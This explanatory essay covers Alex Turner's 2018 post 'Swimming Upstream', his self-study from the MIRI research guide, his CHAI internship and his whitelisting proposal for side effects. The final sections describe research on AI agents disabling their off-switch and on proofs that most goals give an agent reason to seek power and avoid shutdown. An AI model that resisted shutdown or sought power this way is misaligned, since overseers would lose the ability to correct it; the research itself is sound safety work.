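# Alex Turner's "Swimming Upstream" (2018) and self-study as a way into AI alignment research

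## What the post says and where it comes from

Alex Turner published the essay "Swimming Upstream: A Case Study in Instrumental Rationality" on 3 June 2018 under the name TurnTrout. It describes how he left computational chemistry for AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Turner mostly calls the field "AI safety". He had begun his doctorate in autumn 2016, so he was a second-year student with a paid research position and a lot to lose. "Instrumental rationality" means choosing the actions that serve one's goals, and Turner offers his own case as an example. He calls it "one data point for careful planning" and addresses the essay mainly to people trying to enter the field.

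Turner wrote for readers who already knew a fairly small community and its organisations. LessWrong, where the essay appeared, is a discussion site about reasoning and AI that grew up around a long series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, known as the Sequences. Turner credits his deliberate use of them for nearly every change he had made in the preceding months. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran workshops on reasoning and decision techniques, one of which Turner had attended. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research centre at Berkeley that takes summer interns. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that does mathematical research on alignment. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and it took its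 present name in 2013.

In January 2018, Turner had finished the Sequences and was curious about alignment when he saw that CHAI was offering a summer internship. Applicants needed a strong mathematical background and a research proposal. He doubted he could compete but applied anyway, thinking he would at least learn where to focus his effort. He read a survey of open problems, picked the one he liked best, had an idea after about twenty minutes and tried hard to find flaws in it. Some time later, Anna Salamon of CFAR asked him why he was still working on molecules, and he began to doubt the direction of his doctorate. His adviser disagreed with him about how important alignment was. Leaving meant giving up his pay with no promise of money after the summer. CHAI accepted him. He asked everyone he could think of for advice and moved to a new adviser.

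The essay ends before the internship starts, so the success it describes is Turner's move into alignment research. He could not yet know what research would come of it. He says in a footnote that he had each reference to the Sequences in mind at the time and did not fit them to the story afterwards. Readers have only his word for this, and he gave it when things had just gone well for him.

### The textbooks are in the series

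Turner says almost nothing about textbooks in "Swimming Upstream", though it is easy to remember the essay as the story of someone who got into alignment research by teaching himself mathematics from them. In one footnote, he writes that he can keep absorbing mathematics because he enjoys it, but that he had not been sure he would enjoy it and only started because he strongly wanted to help. Other parts of the essay somewhat contradict the textbook story. Turner recalls believing that he had to study for many years before he was worthy of the problem, and he rejects that belief. When he sat down to find a proposal for CHAI, he had not read a single result in the field.

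For the study itself one has to go to the series of posts in which the essay stands eighth, by TurnTrout, in *Becoming Stronger*. Its subtitle is "My journey through the MIRI research guide", the guide being a list of textbooks and papers for people who wanted to join MIRI's mathematical research. Seven posts come before "Swimming Upstream", and five of them are reviews of textbooks:

- *Naïve Set Theory*, by Paul Halmos
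- *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig
- *Linear Algebra Done Right*, by Sheldon Axler
- *All of Statistics*, by Larry Wasserman
- *Analysis I*, by Terence Tao

The other two are "Lightness and Unease" and "Internalizing Internal Double Crux", which is about a CFAR technique for settling conflicts between one's own motives. After June 2018 the series covers reinforcement learning, more analysis, logic and topology, and later Euclid, economics and a manga guide to physiology. It has 22 posts in all.

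The story of the application begins in January, when Turner was only weeks into the subject, and he posted the first review on 28 February 2018. He may well have been reading Halmos by the time he wrote his proposal, but most of the five books probably came too late to help with it.

Readers' votes may contribute to the confusion. "Swimming Upstream" has 77 points on LessWrong, while the seven posts before it in the series have 22 to 40 each, so it is the early post people are most likely to have seen. A much later post in the series, "Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching", has 376 points.

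### The man who had done it before

Turner had a model for all this in Nate Soares, a programmer at Google who in August 2013 started to work through the courses that MIRI then recommended to future researchers. Louie Helm had compiled the list, which appeared on LessWrong as *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*. "Friendliness" was that circle's word for what people now call alignment. The list came with an assurance that a strongly motivated self-teacher could learn the subjects from the books alone by doing the exercises.

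Soares reviewed the books as he read them, under the name So8res. On 30 September 2013, he reviewed Halmos's *Naïve Set Theory* (So8res, 2013, *Book Review*), the book Turner would start his own series with more than four years later. Soares lists the chapters, complains about the notation, and asks who should bother to read the book. He liked how short it was, but thought that the book, written in 1960, showed its age and presented axioms as facts when they are better seen as tools. He suggested that readers look for something more modern, and he was not sure how much set theory AI research needed.

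Soares (2014) reports in *The mechanics of my recent productivity* that he put in slightly less than 500 hours between 11 August and 12 December, usually 30 to 40 a week, alongside his job. He read seven textbooks and finished five. MIRI then invited him to its December workshop for two days and offered to let him stay longer if things went well. They did, and he helped the researcher Benja Fallenstein find a new result in mathematical logic. MIRI then invited him to become a research associate, which meant collaborating unpaid while he kept his job at Google. He joined the staff full-time on 1 April 2014 and became executive director in June 2015.

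MIRI (2014) gave much the same account of Soares when it announced several new team members on 13 March. The announcement, as quoted in the LessWrong post *One medical expansion of MIRI*, said that he had worked through much of the course list in time for the workshop and had shown there that he could contribute, "including writing".

Soares's account does not prove that reading the books is enough. He wrote that he "certainly wasn't starting from a blank slate". He had degrees in computer science and economics, had been good at mathematics since school, had taken real analysis at university, and had looked into type theory and category theory on his own. He had also been donating to MIRI, and he says that signalling his competence and drive to the right people played a part. Two of the seven books turned out to have little to do with MIRI's research. The pace was also hard on him; he lost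 weight and twice caught himself grinding his teeth in his sleep. Like Turner after him, he described himself as a single data point and warned that his way might not suit others.

Turner links to both the Halmos review and the account of the 500 hours in *Set Up for Success* (2018), the first review in his series.

### The guide

Soares wrote the replacement for the old list within a year of studying from it. MIRI (2014) announced the new guide on 6 November as an outline of its current research, with the textbooks and papers a newcomer would need to follow it. Soares chose material more strictly than Helm, who had gathered subjects that seemed useful or at least relevant.

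That work was mostly mathematics. Soares, in *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, explains that nobody understood some parts of reliable reasoning even in theory, so MIRI looked for solutions in simplified settings first. In one of his examples, someone has a complete description of a universe as a computer program, a description of an agent inside it, a list of the agent's possible actions and a ranking of the outcomes, and wants to find the best action. This seems to require working out what would happen after each action and comparing the results. But the agent is a deterministic part of a deterministic program, so it will output exactly one action, and it isn't clear what it means to ask what "would happen" if it did something else. More computing power doesn't help, because the guide's question still lacks a definition of "would happen". Other topics in the guide include how to reason about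 a mathematical fact one hasn't had time to deduce, how a system can trust a successor more intelligent than itself, and how to build a machine that doesn't resist correction.

The emphasis drew objections from the start. The first version had no textbook on artificial intelligence, and one critic argued that a theory of safe AI would be useless if it ignored the shortcuts that every real program has to take. Soares answered with a comparison to chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly, and he didn't need to know the programming tricks of his day to do so. Such tricks became important later, in the work that led to a program that beat Kasparov. Soares thought alignment was still at Shannon's stage. He conceded that knowing the state of AI was useful, and Russell and Norvig's textbook, the second book Turner reviewed, was later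 added to the list.

Goodreads' *A Guide to MIRI's Research* has the nineteen books of an early version. Sorted under the guide's own headings, they look like this:

| Part of the guide | Subjects and authors |
|---|---|
| Basics | Set theory (Halmos); computability and logic (Boolos); probability (Jaynes); probabilistic inference (Pearl); artificial intelligence (Russell) |
| Research topics | Decision theory (Peterson); game theory (Tadelis); provability logic (Boolos); first-order logic (Enderton) |
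| Other tools | Discrete mathematics (Rosen); linear algebra (Axler); type theory (Hindley); category theory (Pierce); topology (Munkres); computability and complexity (Sipser); program verification (Baier) |
| The mission | *Superintelligence* and *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom); *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which is the Sequences in book form (Yudkowsky) |

Later versions of the guide added Wasserman's statistics book and a text on machine learning, and replaced a couple of other books. So four of the five books Turner had reviewed by June 2018 come from the guide, the exception being Tao's *Analysis I*.

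The nineteen books require less reading than the number suggests, because Soares asked for only the first eighteen of Halmos's 25 very short chapters, four chapters on computability and five on probability. He said the subjects under "other tools" were not necessary for understanding MIRI's research. He wanted readers to learn the basics, choose one research topic and go deep into it, and he warned them, "please do not grind away for the sake of grinding away." He advised them to skip what they knew, drop any topic that bored them and replace any textbook they disliked, so Turner's detour into analysis was consistent with the guide.

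Someone at MIRI had to see a person do research before hiring them, as had happened with Soares; finishing the books was not meant to be enough. In the first version, Soares wrote that perhaps the shortest path to a job was to study the material, attend a MIRIx workshop run by a local group a few times, then go to one or two of MIRI's own workshops and show an ability to contribute there. In a later version, he gives two routes, which are getting to know the staff at a workshop or independently solving one of the open problems and telling MIRI about it.

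### What became of the guide

In March 2019, nine months after "Swimming Upstream", MIRI added a notice to the top of its research guide saying that it had only lightly updated the guide since 2015, so Turner had been working from a list that was already some years old. The notice told people with a background in computer science or software to apply for MIRI's workshops on AI risk and for engineering jobs, and said they needed no prior familiarity with its research. For anyone who wanted to understand the research, it recommended starting with "Embedded Agency", an introduction to the problem of agents that are part of the world they reason about, and a general field guide to alignment research. For those who still wanted mathematics, it suggested a set of exercises on fixed-point theorems by the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant had found the introductory class in every subfield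 helpful and the later classes much less so.

Around the same time, a MIRI researcher advised anyone planning to spend two years learning all the mathematics before asking for a job to talk the plan over with someone at MIRI first. The researcher had joined in 2015 and had read hardly any of the books on the list.

MIRI added a second notice in June 2022, which was still at the top of the page in mid-2026. MIRI said it was hiring less, though it had not stopped, and was no longer running the workshops it had recommended in 2019. It referred newcomers to the field guide, an essay on how to get into independent alignment research, and a set of recorded conversations from late 2021. It suggested writing to Buck Shlegeris at Redwood Research, a different organisation, with further questions about getting involved. People still used the book list. In May 2022, for example, *Math Upskilling Notes*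 (Udell, 2022) drew on "the old MIRI research guide".

Soares has since moved a long way from the hope behind the guide. According to a footnote quoted by a commenter in the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he and Yudkowsky both think that people at current levels of intelligence shouldn't try to solve the technical problem of alignment. They would rather people enhanced human intelligence first and left the problem to the smarter humans who result.

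## Learning the mathematics from textbooks

Turner described his study routine in his reviews, usually near the end. He read in the morning, before his classes. In *Set Up for Success* he wrote that he made this the part of the day he most looked forward to. He got up early, made a good breakfast and sat near the fireplace with the book and some paper. He thought trivial inconveniences could be enough to end a habit like this.

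When Turner reached a proof in the book, he sketched his own in his head before reading on. Sometimes he expected the proof to be short and easy, then found that his version wasn't rigorous enough. He had no degree in mathematics, and he used these mistakes to judge how careful he was being.

Turner then did exercises. By the time he reached linear algebra, he would work on a problem for 10 to 20 minutes, then look for a small hint if he was stuck. After the hint, he asked himself where he had gone wrong and what he should have looked at instead. He thought this taught him more than reading solutions did, and he came to need fewer hints even as the problems got harder.

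He checked his answers against a website of solutions, and warned readers that a second site had some wrong ones. He couldn't find an answer key for Wasserman's *All of Statistics*, so he asked friends on Facebook and in a MIRIx chat group. In spare moments he also rebuilt ideas from memory, for example by explaining variance (how widely a quantity spreads around its average) from first principles. One question about variance bothered him so much that he dreamt about it. The total variance is the average spread that will remain once you learn some related fact, plus the spread in what that fact will lead you to expect, and he wondered why the first part wasn't enough. A coin toss that pays £10 or nothing shows why. Once you know how the coin fell, no spread remains, so the first part is zero. But before the toss the variance is 25, and all of it comes from the second part.

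After each book, Turner wrote a public review in which he explained the ideas he had found hardest and admitted what he had forgotten. One reader explained why a polynomial result that had astonished him was less surprising than it seemed, and another gave him a better way to think about degrees of freedom in statistics.

Turner later said that in early 2018 he finished about one book a month alongside his courses. Halmos's book took him just over a week, and Wasserman's took less than two weeks at a few hours a day. The book he worked through most thoroughly took four weeks.

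### One book in numbers

Turner had taken linear algebra as an undergraduate and first learned to write proofs in that course. But in a class on deep learning, he had great trouble remembering what an eigenvalue was. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a linear map scales a vector that stays on the same line.) He decided to relearn the subject properly from Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right*.

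The book has 561 exercises. Turner says he did nearly all of them, except in chapters 8 to 10, where he did a random 15% because he was learning less and less from them. He also skipped exercises when he was confident he would learn nothing from them, or when they required calculus he had forgotten. He puts the total at five hundred proofs, which must be a round number, since he did about 420 if the exercises are spread evenly over the ten chapters.

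The four weeks included one at CFAR and a few days on the statistics book, which leaves about 18 days. So he was doing about 20 to 30 exercises a day during term. Even at ten minutes each, that is about four hours a day. He kept up this pace partly by not writing out a proof when he could sketch a solid one in his head. He guessed that reading the book in the normal way would have taken less than half the time.

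Some of this work went into ideas Turner had already met. In Halmos, he had struggled with the definition of a function as a fixed set of ordered pairs, because as a programmer he thought of a function as something that looks up an answer. He advised readers not to waste an hour trying to build such a thing out of set theory. In Axler's first chapter, he got stuck on the sum of two functions, which seemed to him to add things of the wrong type. Under the ordered-pair definition, the sum is just another set of pairs. If f is {(1, 2), (2, 5)} and g is {(1, 3), (2, 1)}, then f + g is {(1, 5), (2, 6)}. Turner realised that he had been keeping "set-theoretic functions" separate from ordinary mathematical functions. He had read the definition two books earlier, but he only began to use it when he needed it for a second subject.

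By the end of the book, Turner found proofs much easier, and when he didn't understand a concept, he looked at the formal definition first. Before, he could barely keep track of the Greek letters. He had watched a video on eigenvectors before starting the book and got only a vague idea from it. When he watched it again after a few hundred proofs, it seemed to him to show how the world works.

### Studying without a teacher

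Turner spent three hours staring at the proof of Zorn's lemma in Halmos. The lemma is about sets in which some elements rank above others. A subset is a chain if any two of its members can be compared. If every chain has an upper bound in the set, the lemma guarantees an element that nothing else ranks above. Turner understood what this meant and had read other versions of the proof, but he still couldn't follow the argument. He gave up and went to his classes, then understood it on the bus home. He wrote out a proof in his own notation and decided that the one in the book was pretty bad, which a teacher might have told him in a few minutes.

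Turner was more worried about mistakes he wouldn't notice. He might think he had learned the material in the MIRI research guide rigorously enough, then discover at a MIRIx workshop that his standards had been too low. He asked readers for suggestions. A solutions website helps only partly with catching such mistakes, because a beginner whose proof differs from the one given still has to judge whether their own is valid.

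Turner had people to ask, so someone who copies only his reading will have less support than he did. One reader of *Set Up for Success* offered to write explanations of mathematics for anyone on LessWrong who wanted them. A graduate student with more than five years' experience as a teaching assistant later mentioned occasionally answering Turner's questions on Discord. Turner was also at a university, and he had started on Wasserman because he had enrolled in a course on Bayesian statistics without the prerequisites.

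### What he remembered in 2021

In *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching* (2021), Turner concluded that he had failed to retain about 95% of what he read. The number is an impression, since he never tested himself on the books. In one of his examples, he returned to a graph theory textbook four months after reading a third of it and barely remembered the material that had been new to him.

Turner could still write proofs and read mathematics fairly quickly, because every book had given him practice in both. But he forgot definitions and theorems unless he used them regularly. He stayed fluent only in real analysis, and he says this was because his research needed it.

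One gap in Turner's calculus lasted through the whole period. In his 2018 review of Axler, he admitted that he had totally forgotten how to integrate by parts, and said he would probably go through a calculus textbook soon. Integration by parts is a school technique for replacing a hard integral with an easier one; for example, it gives the integral of x·eˣ as x·eˣ − eˣ, plus a constant. In his next review, of Wasserman, he wrote that ideally he would have gone through his calculus books first. He brushed up on calculus in spring 2019, but when an interviewer in early 2020 asked him for an integral that needed the technique, he couldn't do it. He failed the interview and went back to studying algebraic topology, functional analysis and representation theory.

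Turner knew about the gap for about two years and at one point closed it. He says he understood the technique perfectly well but couldn't remember it under pressure. More exercises in 2019 would probably not have helped for long, because he had no occasion to use calculus afterwards.

Turner also blames forgetting for his loss of interest in textbooks. He published his first five textbook reviews within roughly three months, but only eight more in the next two and a half years. For a long time he thought he had lost interest because, in 2018, he hurt his wrists typing up his ideas on impact measures (penalties meant to stop an AI system from causing large side effects) and became somewhat depressed. In late 2020 he decided that this explanation had misled him, and that some part of him had noticed he was wasting his time.

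Turner may be right, but the evidence is weaker than he makes it sound. His enjoyment of textbooks came back when he started using flashcards. He says his wrists took two years to heal, so they must have recovered around the same time. He also thinks his gains in general mathematical skill had begun to level off by the time he was injured. Any of these could have affected how much he enjoyed textbooks.

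### Five corrections

Turner thinks he might have got twice as much out of his studies if he had known five things in 2018. The most important to him is spaced repetition, which he does with a flashcard program called Anki. Each time he gets a card right, Anki waits longer before showing it again, so old cards take up less and less time.

Suppose the gap between reviews doubles each time and Turner never makes a mistake. A card then comes up 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127 and 255 days after he made it, which is eight times in the first year, and once in the second. Someone who adds ten cards a day would have about 80 to review each day after one year and about 90 after two. Turner describes the daily workload as constant, which is nearly true.

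After 71 days he had about 900 mathematics cards and was spending around half an hour a day on them. Anki showed an average of 12 minutes of study a day, over a period in which his reviews were increasing. Another user commented that the program always undercounts, probably because it ignores time spent looking at the answer. In a later comment, someone who appears to be Turner reports reviewing cards on 362 of 365 days, averaging 19 minutes a day, or about 115 hours in the year.

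It is odd that Turner took so long to use Anki for mathematics. In college he had used it to learn to read 2,136 Japanese characters in 90 days, and in 2018, while he was forgetting his mathematics, he was still spending about ten minutes a day on a deck of nearly ten thousand French cards. He had once tried to use Anki to memorise dozens of lines of code for a sorting algorithm, failed, and concluded that it was only good for languages. His advice for mathematics is to keep cards short, hide one part of a statement and recall it from the rest, and remake any card one gets wrong more than four times in the first week. He also adds small problems that he can do in his head, so that he practises using definitions as well as reciting them.

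His other corrections are about how to read:

- **Several books at once.** New ideas need time to settle before the next chapter builds on them. In early 2021 he was reading a quantum computing textbook, a broad survey of higher mathematics and a very easy physics book. Someone had given him this advice early on and he had ignored it.
- **Leaving books unfinished.** He used to finish books for fear of missing something crucial, but crucial ideas turn up everywhere, so one soon notices if one has missed them. He also admits that he had wanted to be able to say he had read the whole book.
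- **Easier books first.** Someone who starts quantum mechanics without linear algebra has to learn the algebra, the physics and the connection between them all at once. Turner thinks this takes longer than learning them one after another.
- **Approximate models.** In 2019 he gave up on a high school chemistry book in its second chapter. The book said that its picture of the atom was wrong, he couldn't work out the correct one, and he lost interest. He now thinks he should have noted the confusion and read on.

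Turner advises leaving books unfinished, though he spent a month on Axler himself. He addresses the advice to people who "just want to become a polymath", and he credits his early reading, including the exercises, with teaching him to write proofs. A person who can't yet write a proof probably needs to work through most of one book. I expect a fifth book done the same way to add much less, and Turner's own account of diminishing returns gives some support for this.

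One reader, who later reviewed *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching*, tried several times to make a habit of flashcards, thinking each time about why the last attempt had failed, but never managed it. The reader solidly endorsed the other four pieces of advice. Turner's experience with analysis suggests that people who can't keep up with flashcards could remember mathematics by starting work that uses it.

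### How much to study

All five corrections are about how to study better. In 2022, after finishing his doctorate, Turner asked whether he had studied for the right reasons, and he counted "catching up" to other thinkers among his mistakes. He had wanted to be more like Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, alignment researchers who knew many fields well, including general relativity and thermodynamics. He felt in debt until he knew as much as they did. A list of prerequisites such as analysis and topology also gave him a clear next step, without which he would have felt adrift.

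Turner didn't regret learning the mathematics, which he listed among the things he was proud of. When a commenter said that the studying still seemed reasonable, he answered that the trouble was his motives. He had studied partly to resemble Yudkowsky, and people on LessWrong praised him for it, which made him more likely to do the next thing for the same reason. He thought that over time this had made him care more about respect and less about solving the alignment problem. He told another reader that wanting to catch up could be fine for someone excited about the skills, but was probably harmful for someone who felt like dirt for lacking them.

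A reader who had also done a doctorate argued in a comment that Turner was being too hard on himself. The reader said that a beginner who finds an expert's paper confusing has usually misunderstood it, so it makes sense to defer at first and to do so less as one learns more. The reader added that by 2022 alignment had some established knowledge of its own, and the well-known researchers had most of it, so trying to catch up with them was a decent way to find out what to learn. The reader worried that newcomers would see Turner's list of mistakes and do the opposite from the start.

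I think this is right about alignment, but it only partly answers Turner. He had been trying to catch up on analysis, geometry and topology, and the people he admired knew physics. A newcomer can have good reason to learn what researchers have found out about alignment without having to learn everything else they know.

Another reply, apparently from Shlegeris himself, supports this distinction. The writer felt bad about having contributed to the pressure, and didn't want fear of being judged to be anyone's reason for studying science. He loved science and often used it for analogies, but he guessed that an hour of applied mathematics or computer science would have helped his research more. When he offered Christiano an analogy from science, Christiano usually knew the same fact already from mathematics or computing. Soares, who had learned a lot of physics, had told him it hadn't helped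 much with research either. The writer advised young people to lean towards subjects that serve their long-term goals, but to spend some time on whatever excites them, because people learn much faster when they enjoy it.

Turner's experience suggests some ways to tell when more study has stopped helping. A learner can open a book finished four months ago and try to state its main definitions. If most of them are forgotten and the learner's current work doesn't need them, the next book will probably be forgotten too. A learner can also ask whether the exercises still teach anything. Turner did this within Axler's book, cutting down to 15% of the problems when he was no longer learning much, but he didn't ask the same about textbooks in general until 2020. Failing at something elementary while studying something advanced, as he did in the interview, is a reason to go back to the basics.

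Reading can become a way of putting off something less comfortable, and this is harder to notice. In 2019 the researcher Daniel Filan suggested that Turner put together a picture of the whole alignment problem. Turner felt that he didn't understand enough and should read more papers first. He later called this a rationalisation, and wrote that he had not been ready but should have done it anyway.

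## Winning an internship and changing advisers

Turner expected CHAI to reject him because he had started to take the alignment problem seriously only a few weeks before he saw the advertisement. He still risked little by applying, since if rejected he would have lost some work on the proposal but could have tried again later.

He looked for a subject in the survey *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and chose the problem of side effects, or how to stop a machine from doing damage that its designers never thought to forbid. In March he explained the method behind his twenty-minute idea in *How to Dissolve It* (2018). Before trying out any ideas, he worked out in detail what a solution would do, how it would respond to different inputs, and whether a vague word was hiding the hard part. He thought people wasted hours adjusting their first idea. When a reader asked for evidence, he said he had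 only his own experience, though he found it convincing.

Another of his examples shows a drawback of inventing things before reading about them. He wanted a number for how unusual a new observation is, given the mean and variance of earlier ones. He hadn't yet studied a statistics textbook, so he put the distance from the mean into a function that levels off at 1. A reader asked whether he had since looked up the standard technique, and he hadn't. Introductory courses teach students to work out how many standard deviations the observation is from the mean, then look up how often a normal distribution gives a value at least that far out.

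Turner had the same worry about his idea for CHAI. He assumed that somebody had already thought of it or that it was obviously flawed, so he tried to break it. He imagined Yudkowsky commenting "actually, this fails terribly because" and let his own mind finish the sentence. He also tested the idea in code, because he didn't trust himself to judge it fairly.

### Whitelisting

A robot told to carry a box across a room as fast as possible may knock over a vase on the way, because its instructions don't mention vases. Its designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but would then have to think of everything else the robot might damage. In Turner's proposal, whitelisting, the designer instead gives the robot a list of acceptable changes to objects, and the robot loses points for any other change.

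A robot is never quite certain what it is looking at, so Turner defined a change as a shift in the robot's beliefs about what an object is. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes four steps and breaks the vase, and it scores 6 points. Going around the vase takes six steps and scores 4, so the robot takes the direct route.

A whitelist adds a penalty of 10 points for a complete change that isn't on it. Before the collision, the robot gives a 90% probability to the object being a vase and 10% to its being a heap of shards. Afterwards, it gives 5% and 95%. The robot has shifted 85 percentage points from "vase" to "shards", so the penalty is 8.5 points. The direct route now earns −2.5 points, so the robot walks around the vase.

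The whitelist specifies the direction of each change, so it can allow shards to become a vase without allowing a vase to become shards. A cruder measure, such as how far all the matter in the room has moved, would punish mending a vase as much as breaking it. Leaving a change off the whitelist only makes the robot miss an opportunity, which is less harmful than leaving a change off a list of forbidden ones. Turner suggested building the whitelist from videos of changes that people accept. He also sketched a version without named categories, in which each object is a point in a space that the robot has learned. The penalty then depends on how far the start and end of a change are from the start and end of the nearest approved change.

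Turner published his test results on 16 June 2018, after the essay. He ran two agents through 100 randomly generated grids no larger than five squares by five. Both learned by trial and error and earned points for reaching a goal quickly, but only one had a whitelist. The ordinary agent broke more than 80 objects. The agent with the whitelist finished every grid without breaking anything as long as it could identify objects fairly reliably, but it failed up to ten grids when Turner made its vision noisier. This shows that the whitelist works in a tiny world that someone has already divided into the right objects.

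Turner listed many remaining problems. An agent that avoids unlisted changes may also stop people from making them, or lock things away so that nothing can happen to them. The penalty could apply only to changes that would not have happened without the agent, but then the agent has to predict what would have happened. Passing a magnet over a hard drive destroys the data but leaves a hard drive, so the agent is not penalised for it. A robot that comes to see a floor as a set of tiles might no longer count pulling up the tiles as damage to the floor.

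A commenter on *Worrying about the Vase: Whitelisting*, the post with these results, objected that the method might help with housecleaning robots but not obviously with superintelligence, and thought such work was best not treated as part of the alignment literature. Turner had already said he doubted the method would hold up in very capable systems. But CHAI was choosing a summer intern, and a beginner shows some of what research requires by having an idea, testing it and knowing where it fails.

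### The decision to leave chemistry

During a shared Uber ride, Turner told Anna Salamon how he was preparing for technical work on alignment. She asked why, in that case, he was working on molecules. He told her he might be biased towards staying where he was, but wasn't sure he could do anything about it. Looking back, he noticed he had been avoiding the question.

He took it up a week later with two CFAR techniques. He used internal double crux, which is for conflicts between one's own motives, and goal factoring, in which a person lists the goals an activity serves and looks for better ways to achieve each one. He concluded that he didn't want to do his current research and would be stuck with it for four more years if he did nothing. He also didn't want to simply abandon his lab.

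CHAI accepted him soon after. He was happy but also uneasy, because he thought it would be easy to do something reckless. He could lose his pay, and if no other professor wanted him, he might have to end his studies or take on tens of thousands of dollars in loans.

He consulted friends at CFAR, other people he knew in the rationality community, and his university's confidential advice services. He also posted to a mailing list of CFAR alumni, and alignment researchers at several universities and organisations replied. He asked himself who else he should consult, and what he would regret not doing first if he switched advisers that day.

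Then he did a pre-mortem, imagining that a year had passed and the move had been a terrible mistake. He thought of a few reasons and dealt with them. He doesn't say what they were, though that would have helped anyone in the same position. He would need years to find out whether the change of career was a mistake, but he had used the technique before on a plan he could check within days. In March he had three free days and more than 400 pages of Russell and Norvig left, and he predicted that he would burn out, get slow at the exercises and want to do other things. He found that he lost most of his exercise time to rereading, so he began doing the exercises straight after each section, which took about 40% less time. He finished in two days, after 24 hours of study.

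Turner also regularly looked for intelligent people who disagreed with him. When he saw that the computer scientist Dan Weld had said something he disagreed with at a 2017 AI conference, he went straight to the interview. He says he prepared himself to lose the argument with his adviser, but he reports no objection that changed his plan.

In a reply under the essay, Turner wrote that his adviser had argued against both the move and alignment research in general, but hadn't taken it personally and had respected his decision. Turner had a new adviser by 3 June.

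In a shorter account, *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), Turner remembers thinking that he would "rather get expelled" than miss the internship, and says that this gave him the courage to find a new adviser, "funding be damned". "Swimming Upstream" presents the move as an example of careful planning. The accounts are consistent if he had more or less decided to go and planned mostly how to do it safely. If so, we can learn little from the pre-mortem and the long list of advisers about how he would have handled a strong reason to stay.

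### Overriding the outside view

Turner thought it clear that most graduate students who disagree with an adviser in this way are mistaken and later regret it. He went ahead because he had a detailed picture of why alignment mattered and had checked it against the objections he could find. He relied on a principle from the Sequences that "argument screens off authority", meaning that once you know all of an expert's reasons, the expert's authority should not make you more confident in the conclusion.

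The principle is sound, but a student rarely knows all of an expert's reasons, and a newcomer to a field isn't well placed to judge them. Turner also gives no figures for how often students regret such a break. One commenter doubted the claim and mentioned the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks progress will have to come from a graduate student who distrusts Hinton's own views. But even if one such student is right, most of the others may be wrong.

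CHAI had read Turner's proposal and accepted him, which was a better reason to change advisers than his confidence in his own argument. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that of 100 students who break with their advisers, 20 are later glad they did and 80 regret it. If 40% of the glad students and 10% of the others had an offer from a good research group beforehand, that makes eight of each. A student with an offer then has an even chance of being glad, up from one in five. An outside judgement can therefore justify expecting a better outcome than usual, though it may still leave that outcome uncertain.

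The advice he collected is weaker support, because many of the people he asked already thought alignment was important. The university's advisers are the most likely exception. He could also be right to leave without winning the argument about alignment. He knew better than his adviser that he no longer wanted to work on molecules, though the adviser probably knew more about what happens to students who change labs in their second year.

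Whether an even chance is good enough depends on what the student stands to lose. Turner could program and had studied machine learning, so he could probably have found a job if the doctorate had fallen through. A student whose visa depends on staying enrolled, or who supports a family on the stipend, could lose much more. It would make sense for that student to get an offer, then a new adviser and a written answer about funding, and only then resign. A summer internship may be possible without changing advisers.

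Getting an internship offer may be harder now, though the evidence here is a single advertisement. The Center for AI Safety's *Research Engineer Intern (Fall 2025)* lists a co-authored paper at a top machine learning conference among the signs of a good fit. Turner mentions no such paper when he describes his own application. The centre pays interns a single stipend of $9,000 to $19,200 instead of a salary.

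### How much he had studied when he applied

Turner had done very little of his textbook study when he had the idea he used in his application. Daniel Filan advertised the internship on LessWrong on 16 January 2018, in *Research internship position at CHAI*, which fits Turner's memory of finding it that month. In *How to Dissolve It*, posted by 21 March, Turner listed side effects among the problems he had solved, but withheld the solution until he had polished it. He wrote there that his run of good ideas had begun about a month and a half earlier, and he later traced the method to the afternoon with the survey. So he probably had the idea in late January or early February. He may not have started Halmos's book by then, since it took him just over a week and he reviewed it on 28 February.

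The date of the acceptance is less certain. Turner spent a week at CFAR between his second and third textbook reviews, and Salamon probably asked her question then, since he was staying at the CFAR house. CHAI's email came a week or more later.

| 2018 | Application and move | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January | Filan advertises the internship | |
| Late January or early February | Turner probably has the idea for whitelisting | |
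| 28 February | | Reviews Halmos |
| 25 March | | Reviews Russell and Norvig |
| Late March to late April | A week at CFAR; probably Salamon's question | Works through Axler, reviewed around 22 April |
| Probably April or early May | CHAI accepts him | |
| 1 June | | Reviews Tao, after Wasserman |
| 3 June | Publishes the essay, with a new adviser | |
| 16 June | Publishes whitelisting | |

Turner doesn't say when he submitted the application, so he may have read Halmos and part of Russell and Norvig by then. He can't have gained much mathematical skill from them, because on 25 March he wrote that proofs were still "inordinately difficult" for him. When he applied, he had experience in programming, a course in deep learning and paid research on generating molecules by computer.

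Turner's internship therefore suggests that a graduate student who can already program may win a place with an original idea and a working test of it. It is poor evidence that textbooks get people into alignment research, though the books could still have helped him once he had started. CHAI's *Congratulations to Our 2017/2018 Intern Cohort!* (2019) says each intern worked on a research project with a doctoral student as mentor, and Turner worked under Dylan Hadfield-Menell. His later research depended on proofs, and in 2024 he credited it partly to the mathematics he had learned.

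### What came of it

Turner soon replaced whitelisting with another impact measure, attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing its own ability to achieve a range of randomly chosen goals. An agent is penalised for breaking a vase, because it can no longer achieve goals that need the vase, and for disabling its off-switch, because it becomes better able to achieve almost any goal. Turner tested the measure in small grids and then in larger, more chaotic worlds. The paper on the larger worlds won a spotlight, a distinction for selected papers, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020.

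From 2019 he also tried to prove that most goals give an agent a reason to seek power. For example, an agent might either be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among three others. If all four outcomes get their scores at random in the same way, each is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the right choice in three cases out of four. Turner proved much more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which won him a second NeurIPS spotlight in 2021. A follow-up extended the results to agents that don't choose perfectly.

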